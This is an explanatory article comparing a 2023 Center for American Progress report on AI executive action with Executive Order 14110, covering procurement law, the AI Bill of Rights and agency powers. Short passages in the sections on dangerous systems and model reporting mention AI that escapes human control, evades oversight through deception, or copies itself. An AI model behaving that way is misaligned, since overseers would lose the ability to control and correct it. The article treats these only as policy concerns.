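# The Center for American Progress's 2023 plan for executive action on AI

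## What was the report, and why did it call for an executive order?

On 25 April 2023 the Center for American Progress (CAP), a think tank in Washington, published *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy. Conner asked President Joe Biden to sign an executive order on artificial intelligence immediately, using powers he already had. The order would put into effect the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding statement of principles that the White House had issued six months earlier.

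CAP describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan institute with "bold, progressive ideas". It gave the report in advance to the news site Axios, which called CAP influential and progressive in its article *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order*.

### Spring 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, had more than 100 million monthly users by mid-April, according to Competition Policy International's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Lays Groundwork For US To Regulate AI*. Alarm about AI had grown too. On 29 March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on an open letter that asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Two days later the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the letter,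 explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking to halt all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

In Congress, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, also announced an effort on 13 April to write a bipartisan AI law. The Senate Democrats' press release, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a "high-level framework" that he had been circulating for months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the framework's main requirement was that companies review and test their AI programs before release and give users the results. Schumer had not yet published a detailed proposal.

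The administration was still gathering views. Biden had met his science advisers on 4 April and told them that technology companies were responsible for making sure their products were safe before releasing them. The Commerce Department had just asked for public comment on how to hold AI developers to account. Conner welcomed that request but did not want the president to wait for the answers.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

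The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. The Blueprint covers any automated system, AI or not, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. That can include a simple scoring formula in a benefits office as well as a chatbot. OSTP set out five principles and illustrated each with harms that had already happened.

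Systems should be safe and effective. Alondra Nelson, who led the work, said at the launch on 4 October 2022 that "the systems you use should work" (*Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*). An independent study found that a sepsis prediction model installed in hundreds of hospitals performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff down with false alarms. Systems should also not discriminate. One hiring tool, trained on data from a mostly male workforce, marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". The privacy principle is that a system should collect only the data it needs and that people should have a say in how others use their data. In one of OSTP's cases, a public housing authority put facial recognition at its entrances and so passed video of residents and visitors to the local police.

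The remaining principles apply when an automated system helps make a decision about someone. People should know that the system is in use and why it produced its result. When a state cut off an older disabled client's home care, the client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm. People should also be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can correct mistakes. OSTP described a patient whose hospital software had mixed up her medication history with her dog's. She found the error, but the doctors were afraid to override the system and she went without pain relief.

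OSTP spent a year consulting on the Blueprint. It held six panel discussions, on subjects from criminal justice to health care, and received 130 written responses to a request for information on biometric technology, according to the White House's *Listening to the American People*. Two listening sessions drew more than 300 people. CAP was one of six organisations that co-hosted the panels, and it took part in OSTP's private meetings. CAP had therefore contributed to the Blueprint that it asked the president to enforce six months later.

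This consultation did not give the Blueprint legal force. On the document's second page, OSTP stated that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", that neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it, and that it creates no right anyone could enforce in court. The principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including police and intelligence work. OSTP had earlier raised stronger options, including having the government refuse to buy products that failed to respect the rights, but it settled on a white paper.

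The White House did pair the launch with a list of actions agencies were taking. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* reported, for instance, that the Department of Labor was stepping up enforcement of the rules that make employers report certain surveillance of workers. It also promised new policies for how the government uses and buys AI, without giving a date. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, a commentary that followed a panel in December 2022, criticized the Blueprint for having no enforcement regime and relying on companies to regulate themselves. It described the carve-out for law enforcement as perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation.

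### Alondra Nelson's column

Nelson, a scholar of science, technology and inequality, is the main personal link between the Blueprint and CAP. She worked at OSTP from 2021 to 2023 and performed the director's duties for eight months of that time, according to *CAP Welcomes Dr. Alondra Nelson as a Distinguished Senior Fellow*. She then joined CAP. Conner thanked her first in the report's acknowledgements and quoted her in its conclusion.

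The quotation comes from a column Nelson published on 11 April, *AI Is Having a Moment—and Policymakers Cannot Squander the Opportunity to Act*. She responded to the open letter by arguing that governments "must start to act rather than pause", and that they can often act on a new technology most quickly by applying existing law. She gave three examples. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had made clear that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applies to hiring software. The US Copyright Office had confirmed that it would not register works without a human author. Italy's data protection authority had used a 2018 privacy regulation to ban ChatGPT until OpenAI was more open about how it handled data.

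Nelson admitted that old laws might not cover everything, and named worker displacement, defamation by chatbots and new kinds of disinformation as possible gaps. She also did not dismiss the graver risks that worried many of the letter's supporters. She thought the president and his national security and human rights officials should prepare for those risks, and that Congress should give him more tools to do so.

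### What an order can do, and what was already in force

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its authority comes from the constitution or from statutes passed by Congress. A president can use one to tell a department how to buy software or to use a neglected power, but not to create a new offence, appropriate money or extend a regulator's jurisdiction beyond what Congress gave it. Orders mostly affect private companies indirectly, for example through the terms on which the government buys from them. The next president can revoke an order unilaterally.

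Executive orders tend to be general, and the detail often comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. OMB writes memoranda that set deadlines, define terms and assign duties to officials. Agencies have to follow these memoranda, but members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce them, and a later administration can replace them as easily as it can replace an order.

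Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, to produce the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), and NIST published the first version in January 2023. The AI RMF is a method for finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system, from design through to everyday use. It deals with properties such as accuracy, reliability, security and harmful bias. It is voluntary and open to any organisation. Because it gives organisations a procedure to follow, it is easier to write into a contract than the Blueprint, which starts from what people are entitled to.

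Conner had earlier executive orders to build on. President Trump signed two on AI in his first term. Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, was mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI research and development. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, is more important here because it dealt with the government's own use of AI. According to the White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, it required certain agencies to follow nine principles when they designed, bought or used AI for purposes other than defence and national security, including that the AI be lawful, accurate, safe, understandable and regularly monitored. Agencies also had to publish inventories of their AI uses, and to fix or retire systems that did not comply. In February 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, added a duty for agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. Data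 & Society's *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023) counts this order among the Blueprint's early effects.

Conner also wanted new guidance to replace OMB memorandum M-21-06 of November 2020, and treated the memo as a follow-up to Executive Order 13960. By the report's own dates, however, the memo is a month older than the order. The memo, "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications", covers how agencies should regulate AI outside government, not how they should use it themselves. The error matters a little because Conner's proposal centred on agencies' own use of AI.

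Federal agencies had binding duties on AI in April 2023, but those duties left out most of the protections the Blueprint would give individuals. At least as the White House summarised them, none of the nine principles entitles a person to be told that an algorithm cut their benefits, or to take the matter to a human.

### The case for acting without Congress

Conner began by arguing that a pause was unlikely because the companies were competing, that it would not cover the full range of present and future harms, and that it would achieve little without a plan for using the time. Competition is a good argument against a voluntary pause. It is a weaker argument against the moratorium that the signatories wanted governments to impose if the labs refused, which Conner did not discuss. Conner seems right about the range of harms, since a pause on training models larger than GPT-4 would not have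 affected the sepsis model or the hiring tool.

Conner thought the history of social media showed that AI labs could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Society had been unprepared for that technology, government had no adequate response, and democracies had suffered. "We cannot allow the Age of AI to be another age of self-regulation," Conner said in the press release, *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*. The report mostly asserts this history rather than demonstrating it. But it also notes that many AI executives were themselves saying that self-regulation would not be enough, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the comparison with social media. Conner expected the labs, if left alone, to race to put products in front of as many people as possible.

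That leaves government, which would ordinarily mean Congress. Conner was pessimistic about Congress, which had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years, and the subject was complicated. He expected that if a law on AI passed at all, "it will likely pass only once". The law would therefore need broad principles that could survive changes in the technology, as well as powers to deal with existential threats later. Conner's only evidence that Congress would get one chance was its past record. If he is right, Congress has a reason to take its time, and somebody else has to act in the meantime.

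Conner wanted the president to act because the executive branch was "poised to move fastest" and already had a plan in the Blueprint. Nelson's examples support the claim about speed, but they also show agencies applying old statutes to AI without a new order from the White House, so speed alone does not justify one. An order could add a common deadline and require action from agencies that had not yet acted. Brookings had found progress across the government uneven, partly because agencies differed in how many staff they could assign to the work.

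An executive order does not last, and Axios pointed out on the day of publication that lasting rules on AI would need Congress. Months earlier, Brookings had reached much the same view of the Blueprint, that legislation might be the only way to secure its rights. Conner conceded much of this. The report's conclusion says that a new order "will not solve all the challenges created by AI", and Conner accepted that there might be no general power to regulate AI tools across the government. The proposed White House council on AI would draft legislation as well as coordinate agencies. Conner told Axios that CAP would urge the administration to use its existing powers and press lawmakers for new laws where they were needed. Conner saw an order's particular strength as allowing the government to "live its values in its own usage of AI".

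This is a sensible answer about how far an order reaches, but the report has no plan for a successor who disagrees and might revoke it. Conner may have had some grounds for optimism, since Biden had left Trump's two AI orders in place and the report proposed to build on them. New America, another think tank, similarly argued in later comments to the second Trump administration that Biden had built on foundations from Trump's first term. The same comments described the AI order that Biden eventually signed as "now-revoked".

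## What did the report ask the president to do, and with what legal powers?

The report makes twelve recommendations with their own headings. Three concern the government's own use of AI, three concern regulation, four concern the economy and public services, and two concern systems that might endanger the public. Conner set a firm deadline for only one of them. The report also makes smaller requests, without headings, that OMB replace memorandum M-21-06 and that Biden quickly fill two vacant posts, US chief technology officer and director of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, had recommended both appointments in a draft report.

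The Center for American Progress's press release lists fewer recommendations than the report. It merges two of the recommendations on regulation and leaves out three others: a report on AI for the public good, designs for better government services, and a study of how to track advanced chips and large computing clusters. That study was the only proposal aimed at the hardware used for the largest models.

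### The government's own AI

Conner wanted OSTP, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to co-chair the new White House Council on Artificial Intelligence. Executive agencies would take part, and independent agencies would be invited. Conner suggested modelling the council on the White House Competition Council and the group that steers implementation of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing.

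Every federal agency would then have to apply the Blueprint to its own AI. Each would send the council a plan within 90 days and implement it by 2024. Even if Biden had signed an order on the day the report came out, agencies would have had only about five months between submitting their plans and the start of 2024. Conner thought they could begin with the inventories of AI uses that they already had to publish.

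Conner cited four members of the advisory committee as evidence that experts supported a binding Blueprint. But those four had asked for the committee to base its own work on a rights-based framework like the Blueprint, which is a weaker request than making every agency follow the Blueprint.

The third recommendation was to use NIST's AI RMF to assess all AI tools that agencies or contractors deploy, and to publish summaries. Conner went further than the advisory committee, which wanted the White House to encourage agencies to use the AI RMF or something similar.

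The president has firm legal authority to direct agencies to do all of this. The Constitution gives the president the executive power, and executive agencies "are not at liberty to disregard lawful directives from the President", as Chief Judge William Pryor wrote in *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026), a case about construction contracts in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The practical limit is money. An agency that promised a human reviewer to everyone who disputed an algorithm's decision would have to pay the reviewers from its existing budget.

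### Contractors and the procurement power

The contractor half of the third recommendation is legally much less secure. Conner wanted all federal contractors and subcontractors to assess "any AI tools they use or deploy". That covers software sold to the government, but also tools contractors use themselves, such as a program a cleaning company uses to sort job applications. Federal contractors employ one in five American workers, according to *The White House*, a chapter of a longer Center for American Progress report from June 2024. This requirement was therefore the 2023 plan's most direct way to affect the private sector.

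The power comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed the Act to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying things, and it lets the president issue policies he "considers necessary" to carry it out, provided they are consistent with it. Presidents have used it to impose wage and price standards, paid sick leave, and rules against discrimination. Courts were often lenient. When President George W. Bush made contractors check the immigration status of certain new hires, a district court required only a "reasonable and rational" explanation of how this helped economy and efficiency, not supporting evidence in a record.

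Biden tested the limits of the Act in September 2021 with an order that led to a Covid-19 vaccine mandate for contractors' employees. By the time of Conner's report, the appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits had upheld injunctions against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with them on 19 April 2023, six days before the report (Mayer Brown, 2023). Conner invoked the Act in one sentence and did not mention any of these cases.

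The courts objected for different reasons. In the Eleventh Circuit, Judge Grant, in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), read the Act as giving the president a power to supervise. The Act and related laws contain well over a hundred sections that tell particular officials what they may do when they buy goods and services. In Grant's view, the president can tell those officials how to use their powers but cannot send them beyond those powers, "however useful such steps may appear". Grant relied partly on a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court doubted that the Act alone could support a ban on job discrimination by contractors, because the Act contains no "specific reference" to the subject. The Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive decides a matter of great economic or political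 significance.

Part of Conner's proposal would probably pass Grant's test. Procurement law lets agencies specify what they need and attach conditions to a purchase, so an agency could surely ask for an AI RMF assessment of a system it was about to buy. It is harder to find a provision that covers the software a contractor uses internally when the government is only buying cleaning services.

In its June 2024 chapter, CAP argued for binding rules on the AI that contractors use to manage their workers, and addressed the case law. It pointed out that the Fifth Circuit had objected to regulating the conduct of contractors' employees, whereas a rule on AI would bind only the employers. It also expected such a rule to cost contractors much less than a higher minimum wage. It argued that the rule would serve the Act's purpose because the government ends up paying for the staff turnover and lawsuits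 that biased hiring software can cause, and for the extra mistakes that workers make under stressful electronic surveillance.

The link to efficiency is plausible, and at least as close as the one the court accepted from Bush. The distinction between employers and employees answers the Fifth Circuit well but not Grant, whose main concern was whether any section of the Act supported the requirement.

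The case law has since shifted. In December 2023, the Ninth Circuit vacated its favourable opinion in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) as moot because Biden had rescinded the vaccine mandate. Appeals courts then disagreed over his $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit sided with the government in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. In November 2024, the Ninth Circuit took the opposite view, holding that the Act does not give a president "unrestrained authority to issue any procurement policy that he desires". Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks Litigation Possibilities* (2026) describes this position as particularly restrictive. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the court revived the states' lawsuit and sent it back to the district court for further proceedings. Three months later, the Fifth Circuit lifted an injunction against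 the same wage, as Schwabe's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Injunction on Federal Contractor Minimum Wage* reports.

Commentators disagreed about the president's procurement power as much as the judges did. Freedman (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, hoped that the Ninth Circuit had signalled the end of a "frequently abused presidential authority". A month earlier, The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) had defended the power on the grounds that choosing whom to do business with is not regulation and that presidents have long set conditions for contractors, so the major questions doctrine should rarely be an obstacle.

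The Eleventh Circuit came close to that position in April 2026. The case concerned a Biden order that generally requires contractors on federal construction projects of $35 million or more to sign agreements with unions. Pryor held that Grant's opinion did not bind the court, because one of the two judges in the majority had agreed only with the result. Pryor reasoned that "necessary" can mean merely convenient or useful, and that Congress does not have to name each condition in advance. The major questions doctrine did not apply to a president acting as a buyer. The Trump administration had kept the order and defended it in court. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* called this a rare defense of a Biden-era rule by the administration.

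In April 2023 a contractor who wanted to fight an AI mandate would have preferred the Eleventh Circuit to the Ninth, but in 2026 they would prefer the Ninth. Pryor's ruling doesn't give the president unlimited power to impose such mandates, though. The court was deciding only whether the builders were likely to prove the order invalid on its face, and the order was clearly connected to the ordinary management of labour and allowed exceptions.

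Contractors can also challenge a requirement one contract at a time. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures* describes a January 2025 ruling in which the Court of Federal Claims found that agencies had broken competition law by requiring union agreements despite contrary findings in their own market research. Contractors might raise the same objection to an AI assessment that small firms could not afford.

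Trump is now relying on the Act for an order that makes contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Associations suing over the order say it lacks a "close nexus" to efficient procurement, according to the National Law Review. In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to block the order, but Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* attributes the refusal to the weakness of the challengers' free-speech case. How far a president can go under the Act still depends on where a contractor sues.

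### Regulating other people's AI

Conner wanted agencies to apply the laws they already enforced to AI. The White House council would require each agency to re-examine and list its legal powers over AI, send the council and OMB a plan for using them "aggressively", and publish the list and the plan. Agencies would also check whether AI in the industries they regulate affected their existing rules, and address any effects in future rules as far as practicable. Conner gave the example of nursing homes that use AI to spot health problems or set staffing levels, which could raise safety and civil rights questions.

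A president can order such reviews, but they cannot close any gaps that agencies find in their statutes. Conner's examples of good practice also came from bodies that a president could not simply instruct in 2023. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were independent agencies, and the Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress.

M-21-06 had already required agencies in 2020 to identify their legal powers over AI, but they largely ignored it. The Center for American Progress cites an analysis by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford, who found that 88 percent of agencies had published no such inventory. Only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have answered in detail, according to *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, the June 2024 report by Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress that contains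 the White House chapter. Conner asked for the lists again without mentioning this failure. Publishing the lists and having a White House council chase late replies might have helped, but the report does not explain why agencies had not complied and proposes no penalty for those that failed again.

CAP and Governing for Impact, a group that works on regulatory policy, later did some of the work themselves. Their report examines the statutes that a sample of agencies act under, covering the White House, labour, education, housing and finance, and makes more than 80 recommendations. One is for OMB to adapt its rules on agencies' own use of AI to recipients of federal grants and loans, where the funding law allows it. That would cover recipients that Conner's contractor mandate left out.

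Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress presented these as proposals for discussion and said they had not analysed the litigation risk of each one. They also expected the Supreme Court to limit or abolish *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court abolished it the same month, which made it riskier for agencies to stretch old laws to cover AI. Axios raised the practical problem that agencies were already understaffed and underfunded.

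Conner's last recommendation on regulation was to amend Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. President Reagan had centralised the review of new regulations in an office within OMB and required agencies to weigh costs against benefits. Clinton's order limited that review to "significant" regulations. Conner wanted agencies to assess how any proposed regulation would or would not apply to AI tools, give the assessment to OMB, and include it in the final rule. If the health department proposed new civil rights protections for Medicare patients, for instance, it would have to explain whether they covered the AI that doctors and hospitals used.

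The president can clearly do this. Biden had revised Executive Order 12866 on 6 April 2023, less than three weeks before the report. But that revision raised the threshold for a "significant" regulation, whereas Conner wanted an extra analysis of every regulation, including the many that have nothing to do with AI. CAP's 2024 version is more practical because it asks for only a brief assessment, and only of significant regulations. It also asks agencies a better question, whether companies' use of AI is likely to stop a rule from achieving its purpose, since a rule could plainly apply to AI and still fail because of how companies use it.

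### Jobs, competition and public services

The report's economic proposals rely on the president's power to order his own officials to study problems and coordinate their work. The AI council would work with the secretaries of Labor, Commerce and the Treasury and the Council of Economic Advisers on a national plan for job losses and other economic effects of advanced AI. Conner quoted a December 2022 report in which the Council of Economic Advisers warned that AI could automate "nonroutine" tasks and so disrupt workers spared by earlier waves of automation. The recommendation does not specify what the plan should contain. Any large programme of retraining or income support would need money from Congress.

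Conner also asked the AI council and the White House Competition Council to investigate competition in the AI market, particularly how much large language models depend on the leading cloud computing companies, and to take "appropriate steps" based on what they found. A White House council can coordinate policy but can't bring an antitrust case, so any enforcement would have fallen to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

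Two further proposals were about using AI well. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, would write a report on AI for the public good. The committee would study how to help agencies meet needs such as housing, health and food, and would hold public discussions with the communities most affected. Under the second proposal, OSTP, OMB, the US Digital Service and the General Services Administration would draw up designs for using commercial AI to give people information and deliver services, with safeguards for their rights. Conner thought this potential had received little attention. Neither proposal needed new legal authority. The press release left out both, along with a third proposal.

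### Dangerous systems

The report's most cautious proposal concerned the gravest risks. Conner wanted the National Security Council and OSTP to assess potentially existential threats from AI, such as "runaway artificial general intelligence", meaning a system that has broad human-level abilities and has escaped control. The two bodies would set out what the president could do with existing powers and advise whether Congress should grant more.

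Conner proposed a study because it was unclear whether the president could stop a dangerous system made by an American company. The report compared the problem to that of TikTok, the video app with a Chinese parent company. Both Trump and Biden had struggled to act against TikTok, even though its foreign ownership gave them legal tools that they would not have against a domestic laboratory. The main one is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions in an emergency, but only if the threat comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. Conner suggested that new AI laws might borrow from the RESTRICT Act, a bill for dealing with foreign technology such as TikTok. Congress eventually passed a law against TikTok, which Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress counted as the one recent exception to three decades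 of near-inaction on technology.

By June 2024 the Center for American Progress (CAP) had found some possible ways around the problem. It suggested that a domestic AI model might count as a partly foreign threat if it was trained or ran on foreign-made chips. This argument is ingenious, but it would bring almost any American business with a computer within reach of a law about foreign threats, and CAP only proposed that the administration explore it. The Communications Act offers another route, since in an emergency it gives the president wide powers over devices that emit radio waves, including smartphones, but using those powers would be a very blunt way to deal with one AI model.

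The Defense Production Act is more promising. It allows the president to demand information from "any person" in order to administer the Act or to study industry's capacity to support national defence. CAP read this as covering, at a minimum, AI that seriously threatened basic services, the economy or public health. Conner had not mentioned the power in 2023. The government could use it to learn what a laboratory was building, but not to shut anything down. CAP also wanted the National Security Council to write an emergency plan with criteria for when to act, and suggested asking the Justice Department for a published opinion on whether the options were legal.

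The remaining recommendation was for the Commerce Department to study how to track the models and hardware involved in training advanced AI. Conner proposed that the department's CHIPS office and the National Semiconductor Technology Center do the study. The options he listed included export controls on software, security features built into chips, and the tracking and licensing of chips and big computer clusters. He cited Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard for these ideas. Commerce already had power over exports and had used it since October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Licensing a cluster that an American company runs in the United States would not be an export control, and Conner did not identify a law that would allow it.

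## How much of the report appears in Executive Order 14110?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, six months after the report came out. The order is much bigger than anything Conner proposed. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. The table compares Conner's twelve recommendations with the text of *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023).

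| Recommendation | Section of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| White House Council on AI | 12 | Close, with a different chair |
| Agencies apply the Blueprint to their own AI | 10.1(b)(iv) | Partial: OMB sets minimum practices for uses that affect rights or safety |
| Agencies and contractors assess AI tools under the AI RMF and publish summaries | 10.1(b), (d) and (e); 7.3(a) | Partial for agencies; no general duty on contractors |
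| Agencies list their existing powers over AI and use them | 2(e), 7, 8 | Partial: instructions by sector, no list |
| Agencies check how AI affects their current rules and deal with it in future ones | 4.3(a), 8 | Partial: some sectors only |
| Amend Executive Order 12866 so that new regulations include an AI analysis | None | Absent |
| National plan for job losses | 6 | Partial: two reports and guidance for employers |
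| AI council and White House Competition Council investigate the AI market | 5.3 | Partial: agencies promote competition; no role for the Competition Council |
| Assess existential threats and the president's options | 4.2, 4.4, 4.8 | Partial: work on particular dangers, no general study of the president's powers |
| Report on AI for the public good | 5.2(h) | Slight: a report on AI in scientific research |
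| Designs for using commercial AI in public services | 10.1(f) to (h) | Partial: help with obtaining AI, no designs |
| Study how to track chips and computing clusters | 4.2(a) to (c) | Exceeded: compulsory reports |

### The council and the Blueprint

The White House AI Council is the closest match. Conner had wanted three White House offices to chair it jointly. Biden gave the chair to his deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, and made the heads of those three offices members, along with 25 other officials. Reed could invite independent regulatory agencies, as Conner had suggested. The council's job was to coordinate agencies and get AI policies carried out on time. Conner had also wanted it to draft legislation, but Biden did not ask it to. He set up a second council under OMB to coordinate agencies' own use of AI. By late January 2024, agencies had reported finishing every action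 due within 90 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

Conner's main request was that every agency apply the Blueprint to its own AI. The order mentions the Blueprint twice. The first mention, in section 2(d), only lists it among the steps on which the administration would build. The second has practical consequences. Section 10.1(b)(iv) told OMB to issue guidance within 150 days that set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the AI RMF:

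- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring the system once it is running
- giving people human consideration and a remedy when a decision made using AI goes against them

The order's six practices reflect most of the Blueprint's principles, but they leave out the right to opt out, the right to an explanation of a particular result, and limits on how much data a system collects. OMB was free to add these, since the practices were only examples of what its guidance should contain. A separate section of the order covers privacy and directs OMB to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers.

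The order also covers fewer systems than Conner wanted. Section 10.1(b)(iv) would not cover software that predicts when an office printer will need repair, for example. That limit is sensible, because consultation and human review cost money and would achieve little in such a case. The exemption for national security systems is more serious. Biden left those to a separate memorandum, which was to set its own risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States. The order's definition of "agency" also excludes independent regulatory agencies.

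The order required OMB to write rules that agencies would have to follow, but it did not itself make the Blueprint binding, even on the agencies it covers. Like the Blueprint, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A person harmed by an agency's software would still have to sue under some other law.

Biden took the Blueprint's ideas further than Conner had in one respect. Conner's requirement covered only the federal government's own AI, but states run many federally funded benefits. Section 7.2(b) required the Department of Health and Human Services to publish a plan on the algorithms that states and localities use in its benefit programmes. The plan was to promote notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Department of Agriculture had to issue similar guidance for its own programmes. These measures come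 much closer to addressing the Blueprint's home-care case than anything in Conner's proposal, although a plan and guidance can't force a state to change its software.

### Contractors and regulators

The order has no version of Conner's proposed rule that contractors assess every AI tool they use, only two much narrower provisions. The first required OMB to find a way to ensure that contracts for AI systems were consistent with its guidance. This requirement is the part of Conner's idea with the firmest legal basis. The second required the Department of Labor to publish guidance for contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring.

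The department did so in April 2024, warning contractors that they could not hand their legal responsibilities over to their software vendors. Two months later, the Center for American Progress pointed out that this guidance was nonbinding, and that neither the order nor OMB's work seemed likely to cover the AI that contractors use to manage staff once hired. The cleaning company that sorts job applications by computer would therefore get government advice on doing so, but none on using AI to set the pace of its cleaners' work. The court defeats over the vaccine mandate may explain Biden's caution, though the order gives no reason for it.

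Biden did try another way to get private companies to use the AI RMF. In Section 4.3, he told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Officials then had eight months to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory, through regulation or otherwise. Conner had relied on the government's power as a customer, but Biden turned to infrastructure regulators, who can impose rules on companies without federal contracts if their own statutes give them the authority.

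On regulation more generally, Biden gave instructions sector by sector instead of asking for the government-wide inventory of powers over AI that Conner proposed. The Attorney General had to call together the heads of the federal civil rights offices to discuss using their powers against algorithmic discrimination. The housing department had to explain how fair housing law applies to software that screens tenants. The health department had to write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development and identify where it might need new rules or new powers from Congress. That last task is very like Conner's inventory, but it covers only one subject in one department.

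The order only encouraged independent regulators to act. For instance, it encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to consider acting against AI-generated robocalls. All of this could produce useful rules, probably sooner than agencies would complete a government-wide inventory, a request they had already ignored once, but it would not show where the gaps were. In June 2024 the Center for American Progress was still asking for the complete inventory and for the change to Executive Order 12866 that Biden had left out entirely.

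### Jobs, competition and public services

Conner proposed a national plan for job losses, but section 6 of the order calls for two reports within 180 days. The Council of Economic Advisers would report on AI's effects on the labour market. The Secretary of Labor would report on how well existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, could help workers displaced by AI, and on options for strengthening those programmes, including new laws. The second report could have been the first half of a plan, but the order does not require anyone to choose among the options or pay for them.

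The Labor Department also had to publish best practices for employers and make clear that employers must still pay workers monitored by AI for all the hours they work. These measures deal with how employers treat the staff they keep, which Conner's recommendation did not address.

Conner's worry about competition also appears in section 2(b) of the order, which refers to dominant firms that might use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors. Conner wanted an investigation. Section 5.3 instead tells agencies already making AI policy to promote competition as they do so, and encourages the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers. Conner also wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center to study the tracking of chips, but section 5.3 mentions the centre only to open its membership to start-ups and small firms.

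Conner's two proposals for using AI well had less effect on the text. One was for a report on AI for the public good, but the order instead has the president's science advisers report on AI's role in research into major social and global problems. The other was for designs for better public services, but the order has measures to help agencies get access to AI. For example, it discourages them from banning generative AI outright and tells the General Services Administration to make AI products easier to buy.

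### Compulsory reports on the largest models

The order went well beyond Conner's proposal for the most powerful systems. He had asked for a study of tracking them, but section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies under the Defense Production Act.

The duty applies to "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about:

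- its training plans and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the company protected them
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what it had done to reduce the dangers

Until NIST wrote testing guidance, the order required the company to report any tests it had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and the possibility of the model copying itself. The order did not require the company to hand over the model's weights.

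Because dangerous abilities are hard to define in advance, the order set provisional thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days, though real training runs take longer because chips do not reach their theoretical maximum.

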